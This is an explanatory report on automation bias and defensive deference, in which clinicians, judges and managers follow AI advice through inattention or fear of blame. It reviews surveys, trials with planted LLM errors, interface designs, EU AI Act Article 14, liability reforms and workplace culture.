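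Alarms don't always frighten doctors into compliance, either. One family doctor said of existing computer warnings, "I just quickly click through to get them out of my face". Another wanted to use AI to support decisions already made, by showing reluctant patients that the computer had also flagged a concern. Like the judges who quoted risk scores to alleged victims, this doctor would use the machine to persuade someone else.

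Fear of liability is common among doctors, but it isn't specific to overriding AI. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 German physicians, most of them radiologists, in 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 82.5% were worried about liability for errors, a concern that could make a doctor follow an AI, override it or refuse to use it. About 63% thought physicians should be responsible for wrong diagnoses involving AI, and 57% thought manufacturers should be (respondents could choose more than one answer). Only about a third had used AI at work, so many were predicting how they would feel.

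When Heinrichs and colleagues interviewed another 13 physicians in December 2023, several described something much closer to automation bias. One said that under pressure "I simply wouldn't check it anymore". A radiologist worried that once the AI had found one abnormality, doctors would consider the case solved and stop looking for others. Another said that colleagues were easily convinced of a wrong answer if it came from an AI, while some rejected correct answers just to oppose the AI. One interviewee thought that if an AI contradicted them, they would have to work out how to disprove it. That could be healthy curiosity, but it could also mean that the burden of proof had shifted to the doctor.

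Counting these remarks can't establish that automation bias is more common in Germany and defensive deference more common in the United States, because the two studies asked about different things. Stroud and colleagues asked about risks in stories that included a suicide warning, which naturally brings lawsuits to mind, while Heinrichs and colleagues asked how people and machines would work together, which raises the subject of dependence. A sample of thirteen people can show that doctors recognise a problem, but it is too small to show how many have it.

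Unlike many of these doctors, the radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey all used the software they described. But a radiologist who feels legally vulnerable may still override the software often, despite worrying each time.

A more direct survey would ask doctors about one recent case in which they disagreed with the software, and whether they would have made the same decision if nobody else could ever see the AI's result. The answers could reveal defensive deference that no court record or hospital log would show.

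Even then, the answers would miss much of the overreliance caused by automation bias. Someone who accepted a false alarm without checking it usually doesn't know there was anything to disagree with, so they would have no such case to report. Someone who deferred out of fear is more likely to remember it, because they noticed the conflict at the time. A survey could therefore find mostly defensive decisions among people who mostly make thoughtless ones. After a mistake comes to light, people may also remember doubts they never had, because having doubts sounds better than not checking. To guard against that, researchers would need to record doctors' opinions before anyone knew whether the AI was right.

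## Which changes to training and interfaces reduce automation bias?

Some kinds of training and some displays reduce automation bias, but others only change how often people follow the machine's advice, without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a user accepts every answer, scoring 90. A stern warning then makes the user override every fifth answer at random. The user now accepts 8 wrong answers instead of 10, but also rejects 18 right ones, and the score falls to 74. If training instead taught the user to recognise half of the wrong answers, but also led them to reject 3 right ones, the score would be 92. The warning would still look successful in a trial that measured only how often people accept wrong advice.

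### Letting people see the machine fail

Trainers can try to interrupt the long run of correct outputs that makes people complacent. In a 2008 experiment, 24 people worked with a simulated industrial process and an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to respond. People who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later looked up significantly more of the information they needed to check its recommendations, though such training may not remove complacency completely. Following a false recommendation was associated with high complacency, but not every complacent person made that mistake.

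Telling people about an AI's failures seems to reduce automation bias less than showing them the failures. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard misjudged three applicants per job, and participants could discover this only by opening the pages behind the first screen. One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and that participants should check everything before deciding.

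For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed pages about applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8.3 for people who had no warning. But they did not choose significantly better. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five best applicants for the first job, compared with 4.10 for the unwarned group, and 4.39 compared with 4.46 for the second. These scores were already close to the maximum, so the warning had little room to help. The warned group still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. If a warning mainly makes people more satisfied with decisions that are no better, it could do some harm.

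A radiologist who defers to the AI out of fear might doubt it more after seeing more of its failures, but still defer. The training could help indirectly if the hospital ran it, because the radiologist could later point out that the hospital knew about the false alarms.

### Teaching AI literacy

AI literacy courses teach what AI systems can and can't do and how to question their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial of trained physicians described earlier, which took place in Pakistan in 2025. The physicians' course had covered the capabilities of language models, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The suggestions came from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of the physicians consulted, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

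Physicians who received AI suggestions without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group. Because only half the cases contained errors, the effect in those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

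To measure how much such a course helps, a trial would have to give both good and flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians. It would also need to measure whether trained physicians still accepted the good advice, since a course that made them distrust all advice would also lead them to reject the flawed advice.

A course that teaches physicians that language models make mistakes may fail because the lesson is too general. Physicians can know this and still be unable to tell which of six fluent diagnoses is wrong. The course also doesn't help physicians who have already spotted the mistake and accept it only to protect themselves.

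### Why training works in some settings and not in others

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, but some training does reduce it. The results differ partly because the trainees faced different tasks.

Training seems to help most when people have something specific to check and an easy way to check it. In the process-control experiment, the aid made a specific recommendation and participants could look up the data behind it. Skitka's training helped students resist the aid's wrong instructions, but didn't help them notice events the aid failed to report. The physicians in Pakistan had a specific suggestion to check, but they had to work through much of the diagnosis themselves to check it.

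The results also depend on whether a study measures checking or the quality of decisions. Exposure to failures increased checking in the process-control experiment, and so did the warning on Kupfer's dashboard, but more checking did not lead to better hiring choices. People also stay alert more easily in a short experiment soon after training than after six months in which the machine has almost always been right. No trial has varied all of these conditions together, so this explanation fits the results but is untested.

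Even well-trained people may decide that checking the AI's answer isn't worth it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models this choice, assuming that people know how accurate they and the AI are. In the model, a person gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ if they work out the answer themselves. They accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus λ/(γ + β).

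Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 10 and the effort of checking is worth 2. Avoiding that effort is then worth 2/20, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. A person who would be right 80% of the time therefore accepts advice from an AI that is right only 72% of the time, even though they know they would do better alone. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change incentives instead of training people or improving explanations. The model doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because training or a better display could also reduce the effort of checking. Halving it would reduce the 10 percentage points to 5, and the person would then reject an AI that was right 72% of the time.

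### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then have to attempt the task themselves, and they have their own answer to compare with the advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports that this significantly reduced overreliance in earlier experiments, although people disliked it.

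Their own experiment, with 628 participants, shows how easily the benefit can disappear. Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and abilities. A simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, while people working alone were right about 30% of the time. One group saw the AI's choice and an ordinary explanation from the start. Another group chose first and then saw the AI's choice with an explanation of why it was better than theirs.

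When the AI was wrong, the group that chose first followed it 59% of the time, and the group that saw everything at once followed it 58% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing first. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because no group chose first and then saw an ordinary explanation. The pathologists in Rosbach's study and the players in Klingbeil's trust game also gave their own opinions first, and some still switched to bad advice.

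Whether doctors saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers made little difference to their overall scores. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

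This trial is a weak test of automation bias because the AI scored about 90% on its own and the researchers planted no errors. When advice is that good, anything that encourages people to keep their own answers can lower their scores. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In the trial, clinicians who answered first gave their answers to the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was apparently repeating some of the clinicians' opinions, which made its analysis less useful for finding their mistakes. A system that asks for the person's answer first should hide it from the AI until the AI has finished its analysis.

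Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's could help someone who defers out of fear of blame, but only if the first answer is recorded, since a private one wouldn't protect them. A radiologist who has written "no aneurysm" before seeing the software's mark can show that they examined the artery, and mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read a scan both without and with AI. However, if the first answer was wrong and the radiologist kept it after seeing the mark, the record would show that too.

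### Explanations and the parts of the advice

Explanations that expose bad reasoning should help people reject bad advice, but explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated these effects in an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high.

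An AI judged each listing from its photographs and its specifications, such as mileage and equipment. Some participants saw only this overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Half of each group also saw written explanations. The overall verdict was right for 75% of the listings.

| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Overrode the AI when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
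|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the fullest. But the fullest display did not make people noticeably better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. They agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and scored higher because it was usually right. They overrode 35.4% of its wrong verdicts with the fullest display, down from 43.8% with the simplest.

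The same change in behaviour would be harmful with a less accurate AI. The fullest display would beat the simplest one only if the AI was right more than about 47% of the time, assuming people still followed right verdicts and overrode wrong ones at the rates in the experiment. Overall, participants did not trust the AI too much. Agreeing with every verdict would have made them right 75% of the time, and about two-thirds of their overrides rejected a correct verdict. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the AI's errors participants accepted but would have avoided alone.

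When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the study was designed so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement between independent sources is usually good evidence, but these verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants also never learned whether their decisions were right, so they could not discover that agreement did not make the AI's advice more reliable.

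Kupfer and colleagues also tried splitting up the advice. Some participants saw a single score for each job applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For the first job, participants who saw separate ratings spent longer on the opening screen, about 181 seconds compared with 106. But they didn't check the underlying information more, and their choices were no better.

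Explanations without separate verdicts gave a slightly more hopeful result in the car experiment. Across the displays, explanations led people to follow correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). People overrode wrong advice only slightly less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), a drop that could be due to chance. The data do not show that explanations helped people find errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest that an explanation of how the AI reached its verdict adds no new evidence about the car.

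The format of an explanation can matter a good deal when readers have the expertise to check it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on radiologists who used a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2% compared with having no model, and by 9.7% compared with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. The list increased the risk that radiologists would follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists can compare each step with the image and notice where the reasoning goes wrong, while a list gives them less to check.

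Steps are useful for checking an answer only if they reflect how the system reached it. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction. Different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a small change in the input can change the explanation.

For someone who already doubts the advice, an explanation may matter more as a written record than for any insight it gives. If it contains an obvious mistake, such as describing a shadow that isn't there, the radiologist can quote the mistake to justify an override. The radiologist could also cite a conflict between the separate verdicts, even though such a conflict did not change the car buyers' minds. But a fluent, plausible explanation on file, or two verdicts that agree, would make an override look more reckless if it went wrong.

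### Showing how reliable the advice is

People could discriminate better if they knew which advice was likely to be wrong. Mishra and colleagues note that the displays that improved discrimination in other experiments showed this kind of information, such as the chance that the advice was correct or how uncertain the AI was about a particular case.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy signals with 72 physicians who had all had AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced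 each rating by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning than those who did not, with a likely range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This is the most encouraging result among these interface changes because it comes from a randomised trial that tested physicians with serious errors. It also suggests that a signal about the particular case can help beyond general training. But the overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice. Since half of the recommendations were wrong, physicians might also have scored higher by trusting ChatGPT less in every case. In a clinic where one recommendation in twenty was wrong, the same caution could easily do more harm than good. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might have produced the improvement.

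The traffic-light rating is also advice from a machine. If the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and have even less reason to check it. The car buyers' response to agreeing verdicts suggests that many people would be persuaded by the two together.

Reliability signals might also make people who defer out of fear either more or less likely to defer. A red light gives a doubting physician written support for an override, much as mock jurors were more forgiving when they knew that half of an AI's alarms were false. A green light makes an override harder to defend, because a physician who thinks the diagnosis is wrong would have to reject both the advice and the signal that it was sound. Defensive deference could therefore decrease where the signals detect errors and increase where they miss them.

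### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems for hiring, courts and medicine. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output automatically or too much. This requirement applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

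Under the 2024 text, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The trials only modestly support relying on awareness. The physicians in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, and the warning on Kupfer's dashboard increased checking without improving choices. Article 14's provisions on understanding and interpreting output could do more if they led providers to build displays that made errors easier to find. But the article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should be able to catch, so a provider could comply with a display that mostly makes the advice more persuasive.

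Reminding people of their legal duties may not add much either. Kupfer and colleagues told a third group that EU data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. They also told the group that its members had to verify the dashboard's assessments, were responsible for the decision and would be questioned about their reasoning. These participants felt more responsible than those without the notice, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. Most were students, and their decisions affected no real applicants, so professionals might take such a notice more seriously.

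Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals more directly with overseers' knowledge than with the personal consequences they could face for a decision. It requires that overseers be able to override the system, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training and authority. Neither article covers what should happen to an overseer whose override turns out badly. Radiologists who are fully aware of automation bias could still order every scan the software suggests because they are afraid of being sued.

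## Which changes to incentives and accountability reduce defensive deference?

The most direct way to reduce defensive deference is to make overriding AI less risky for the person who does it. Lawmakers, employers and software designers could all help, but most of their options are supported only by argument. The relevant experiments have mainly measured how much people blame a radiologist or how managers respond to imagined situations, rather than whether professionals stop following advice they doubt.

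| Remedy | Personal cost it changes | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for reasoned overrides | The extra penalty for a mistake made against advice | Argument |
| No-fault compensation | The risk of a lawsuit after any mistake | Argument, and experience with schemes that predate medical AI |
| Telling courts the AI's error rates | Blame for having contradicted the AI | Experiments with mock jurors |
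| Recording reasons for accepting advice too | The extra paperwork for an override | Argument |
| Judging the process | Punishment for a careful decision that turned out badly | Argument |
| A workplace where people can admit errors | The reactions of managers and colleagues | A scenario experiment that did not involve AI |
| Changing when the AI gives advice | None, but fewer decisions carry the penalty | A mathematical model |

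### Reducing the legal risk

A legislature could protect doctors who override an AI for a stated reason. If a radiologist had examined the scan and recorded why the AI's flag looked false, a patient's lawyer could still argue that the reading was careless, but could not use the flag as evidence. In the earlier bail example, a similar rule would remove the extra penalty of 4 for a bad release against advice, raising the judge's threshold for detention from 0.11 back to 0.20.

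Protection can also go too far. Suppose a judge who overrode the advice faced only half the usual penalty for a bad release, 2 instead of 4. The threshold for detention would rise to 1/3, and the judge would release people they would have detained without the algorithm. The rule should therefore remove the extra penalty for contradicting the AI but keep the ordinary responsibility for a bad decision.

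No-fault compensation would change more. It pays patients for unexpected injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes New Zealand's version, which began in 1974. Injured patients there cannot sue for damages and instead apply to a public body, which decides whether the injury was an ordinary consequence of the treatment. Between 1992 and 2005, patients also had to show medical error. Dropping that requirement gave more patients access to compensation but raised the cost.

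Holm and colleagues mostly discuss doctors who follow bad advice. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who believes that an AI system diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% probability to the wrong condition, and the doctor starts a dangerous treatment. They suggest that overruling the system may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone, and they argue that doctors in this position are usually not negligent.

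A no-fault scheme would protect both this doctor and one who overrode good advice. That should reduce defensive deference, because following doubtful advice is safer only if the law treats the two doctors differently. It could also reduce defensive medicine in general, such as ordering unnecessary tests. *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2005 survey in which 93% of 824 American physicians reported practising defensive medicine. Protecting only doctors who override advice would not remove the older fear of liability behind it.

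Critics usually object that no-fault schemes cost more and give doctors less reason to be careful. The schemes also don't protect doctors from blame by employers and colleagues, or from regret after ignoring a correct warning. Researchers could look for an effect on deference by comparing how often radiologists in New Zealand and the United States override the same software, though the two health systems differ in many other ways.

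There is better evidence for telling courts how often the AI is wrong, because mock jurors were more lenient when they knew. But figures showing that an AI almost never raises a false alarm would probably make overriding it look worse. Disclosure therefore helps people who work with error-prone software more than people who have good reason to reject a rare mistake by accurate software. It also reduces deference only if radiologists expect the jury to hear the figures, and the experiments didn't test radiologists' behavior because they studied only jurors.

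Mock jurors were also more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan twice, once without AI and once with it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein points out that reading twice takes longer, so each practice would have to weigh the legal benefit against the extra time.

### Records and reviews

If only people who override the AI have to explain themselves, accepting its advice is the easier choice. In the bail example, a paperwork burden of 0.5 lowered the judge's threshold for detention from 0.20 to 0.10. If accepting the advice required the same paperwork, the two burdens would cancel out and the threshold would return to 0.20. But equal paperwork doesn't remove the fear of a bad outcome. With the extra penalty of 4 still in place, equal paperwork would raise the threshold only from about 0.06 to 0.11.

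People may also fill in the form without thinking. Kentucky judges could reject a recommendation by writing "flight risk", and a radiologist could accept every flag by writing "agree with AI". A form that asked what the radiologist saw at the marked spot would be harder to complete without looking, so it might reduce automation bias as well. To save time, a hospital could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, as long as the sample included both accepted and rejected advice.

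Reviewers could judge a radiologist's reasons for following or overriding the AI without knowing how the case turned out, so that a bad outcome would not bias them. In some cases the hospital could also hide the AI's output, since reviewers may otherwise treat agreement with it as a sign of good work. A careful override that ended badly would then not count against the radiologist in the review, though the patient could still sue. The hospital should still tell radiologists the outcomes so they can learn from them, but it shouldn't grade a radiologist on a single bad outcome.

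### Workplaces where people can admit mistakes

Many people fear their boss more than a court. In the survey of German public managers described earlier, Artinger and the other researchers identified a team's response to failure, whether it looks for someone to blame or for what went wrong, as a major cause of defensive decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Defensive decisions in public administration* adds that managers were less likely to decide defensively if their teams could voice concerns without fear. But managers who decide defensively may remember their teams as less open, so a survey can't show which came first.

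Marx-Fleck and colleagues surveyed the same 153 people twice. Those who felt psychologically safe, meaning able to take personal risks in their team, made fewer defensive decisions, while those who felt their jobs were insecure made more. Job insecurity could matter a great deal when people work with AI, because someone who fears that the software will replace them may also fear disagreeing with it and being found wrong.

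In an experiment reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues gave 315 managers in a large organisation workplace scenarios that varied in psychological safety and authentic leadership. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) describes authentic leaders as fair, honest and consistent. Managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario had neither psychological safety nor an authentic leader. An authentic leader made up for a lack of safety but did not reduce defensive decisions further when people already felt safe.

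The experiment is better evidence than a survey because the researchers controlled the conditions. It suggests that a fair boss can help even where the wider culture punishes mistakes. However, managers' answers to a scenario may differ from what they would do with their own careers at stake, and the experiment did not involve AI. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. They call this a first estimate, and better leadership would not necessarily recover the money.

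The result probably applies best to offices, where the person most likely to punish an override is a manager. A hospital director can promise not to discipline a radiologist for a reasonable override, but can't promise that a jury won't hold the radiologist liable for it.

### Changing when the AI gives advice

Designers can also leave the penalty as it is and reduce the number of decisions it affects. McLaughlin and Spiess derive three ways to do this from their model:

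- The algorithm can give the recommendation that is costly to overrule less often.
- It can give a neutral "don't know" when it has no clear answer.
- If it produces risk scores, it can withhold those close to the point where the best decision changes.

They illustrate the first two with a simple setup. A judge and an algorithm each have one piece of information about a defendant, a number between 0 and 1. The defendant will turn out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The judge sees only their own number and the algorithm's recommendation. The table applies the costs from the bail example to this setup and shows the average loss per defendant, not counting the judge's personal penalty.

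| What the algorithm offers | No extra penalty | Extra penalty of 4 | Extra penalty of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| "Detain" for half of defendants, "release" for the rest | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.223 |
| "Detain" as often as is best given the penalty | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| "Detain", "release" or "don't know" | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.142 |

Recommending detention less often barely helps here. Even with a penalty of 95, the best design recommends it for 45% of defendants instead of 50%, which removes only about a tenth of the harm the penalty does. Adding a "don't know" option helps much more, but mostly because three possible messages give the judge more information than two. It reduces the loss by 0.078 with a penalty of 95, and would reduce it by 0.067 even without a penalty.

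Withholding risk scores is different because it gives the judge less information. In another of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, detaining someone unnecessarily and releasing someone wrongly are equally bad, and the judge treats a high score as a recommendation to detain. If wrongly releasing someone with a high score is twice as bad for the judge as usual, withholding all scores between 40% and 60% removes just over half of the harm done by this penalty. If the judge faces no penalty, withholding the same scores only makes decisions worse. Before withholding information, a designer therefore needs to know whether people are deferring out of fear.

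All of this assumes that doctors won't be blamed for what they do when the software gives no clear answer. A patient's lawyer might ask why a doctor didn't order another test when even the software was uncertain. The doctor would then have no recommendation to cite in defense, and would have a new reason to be cautious.

McLaughlin and Spiess later tested different kinds of advice on 1,083 people, who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type. All of the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants chose correctly 69.5% of the time without advice and 76.2% of the time with advice based on the algorithm's best prediction. Withholding some of that advice raised their accuracy to 78.8%.

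The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that always gave advice but ignored the engineering applicants when calculating its recommendations. It sometimes advised against hiring good engineers, so participants had to override it to hire them. They could do this safely because their bonus depended only on being right. A manager who was afraid to override the algorithm would have turned those engineers away. Advice that works best when people feel free to reject it may therefore work badly when they are afraid to.

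How people react when an AI gives no advice also depends on how skilled they think they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with help from an AI. The AI advised some people on every decision and showed others "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

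Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes stayed silent accepted the final advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. For everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after silences (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but this difference could be due to chance. The confident group also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes stayed silent. Constant advice seems to have tired them. When their first answers were wrong, confident people who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on but 41% later, while acceptance did not fall among those who experienced silences.

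This experiment doesn't test McLaughlin and Spiess's remedy. Their model predicts that people use their private knowledge better when advice is missing, while Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people accepted advice once it returned. The participants also risked no blame, and the advice was always good. But the result suggests that, because professionals tend to be confident, withholding some advice could make them more willing to accept the rest, including any that is wrong.

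### Would more overrides make decisions worse?

The main objection to all these remedies is that people often override AI badly. In a large American city, Angelova and colleagues compared each bail judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone did not make a judge look worse. Overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. A new law that made these judges more willing to override could easily do harm.

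The threshold model makes the objection stronger. Judges who fear a penalty still override when they feel very sure, so removing the penalty mostly adds overrides they feel less sure about. If their most confident overrides are already worse than the algorithm's choices, there is little reason to expect the additional ones to be better.

However, fear may cause some of the bad overrides too. The less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The additional detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct. Angelova and colleagues interpret them as an overreaction to a vivid event that carried little information. But a judge who feared public blame for a similar crime would behave the same way, and protection from blame might then make that judge override less.

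The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits everyone.

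The aim should be to get useful private information into decisions, and the number of overrides is a poor measure of that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new protection leads ten judges to make 20 extra overrides each. Nine of them are each right 8 times, and the tenth is right 15 times. That gives 87 good overrides and 113 bad ones, so decisions get worse. Now suppose the protection covers only overrides based on a relevant fact the algorithm didn't have, such as a place in a drug treatment programme. If the nine judges each make only 4 extra overrides, 3 of them right, and the tenth still makes the same 20, there are 42 good overrides and 14 bad ones. Real judges, however, might learn to cite a fact that had little to do with their decision.

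A court could also give more freedom to judges with good records, but those records are hard to compile because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues needed cases assigned to judges almost at random to get around this problem. A radiology department could compile records more easily by having other radiologists reread a sample of the scans on which a colleague overrode the AI. There is little to gain from discouraging deference where people have no useful knowledge beyond the AI's, because even defensive deference may then lead to the right decision.

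### When the remedy doesn't match the cause

A clinician might think there is a 15% chance of disease, which would normally be too low to justify a test, but order one because the AI recommended it. If fear has lowered the clinician's threshold for testing from 20% to 11%, a course on AI errors will help only if it brings the estimate below 11%. Learning to recognise a common false alarm might lower the estimate to 5%, and the clinician would then override the AI, but a general reminder that AI makes mistakes might lower it only to 13%, and the clinician would still order the test. The hospital might then wrongly conclude that the clinician hadn't been paying attention.

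Punishing bad outcomes more severely can increase defensive deference. An official in a benefits office might doubt many of the software's fraud warnings but reject the flagged claims anyway. A manager who notices the wrongly rejected claims might respond with harsher punishment for bad outcomes. But a fraudulent payment is easier to discover than an honest applicant who gave up, so most of the punishment will fall on officials who approved a flagged claim. The official will then reject even more flagged claims. Tougher targets can also lead people to protect themselves in worse ways. UC Riverside gives the example of Wells Fargo employees who created fake accounts because they feared losing their jobs if they missed their sales goals.

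Legal immunity for overriding the software does little to change the behavior of a radiologist who accepts its marks without looking, because this radiologist isn't holding back any overrides. If the immunity also covers mistakes made by following the software, it removes one of the radiologist's reasons to check. The objection that no-fault schemes weaken deterrence is strongest in this case.

An employer that doesn't know whether its staff defer to AI out of fear or inattention could try a cheap remedy for each in different departments, then measure how many decisions were correct as well as how many overrode the AI. Reviewing how randomly chosen decisions were made is a sensible place to start, because it gives inattentive people a reason to check the AI's output and fearful people a way to show that they overrode it carefully.

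### Collecting doubts that people keep to themselves

The difference between the two causes matters more when many people use the same system. Suppose 25 radiologists at different hospitals use software that often mistakes a harmless bend in an artery for an aneurysm. All of them order follow-up scans, so to the developer, all 25 seem to agree with the software.

If the radiologists are deferring out of fear, the records omit their own judgments, but the developer can still learn about the mistake by asking them privately. A majority of the 25 would be right about 85% of the time if each radiologist judged this type of mark correctly 60% of the time and their errors were independent.

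If the radiologists accepted the software's marks without examining the arteries, a private survey would show 25 people agreeing with the software, but their agreement would add no information. The same would be true if they looked but let the software change their minds, unless someone had recorded their first opinions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made people's answers more alike and reduced the accuracy of the group's combined judgement.

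A private channel for doubts has to be safe to use. A radiologist who reports doubting a mark but orders the scan anyway creates evidence that they put a patient through a test they thought unnecessary. Few people will report such doubts if a lawyer or employer can obtain the report. Anonymous reporting would help. No-fault compensation might too, as its supporters expect it to make doctors more willing to report errors.

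If the problem is automation bias, the hospitals would have to collect the independent judgements that radiologists never formed. They could have radiologists read a random sample of scans without the software and compare their readings with its marks. This takes more work than a survey, but it would reveal the software's mistake even if no radiologist had noticed it.
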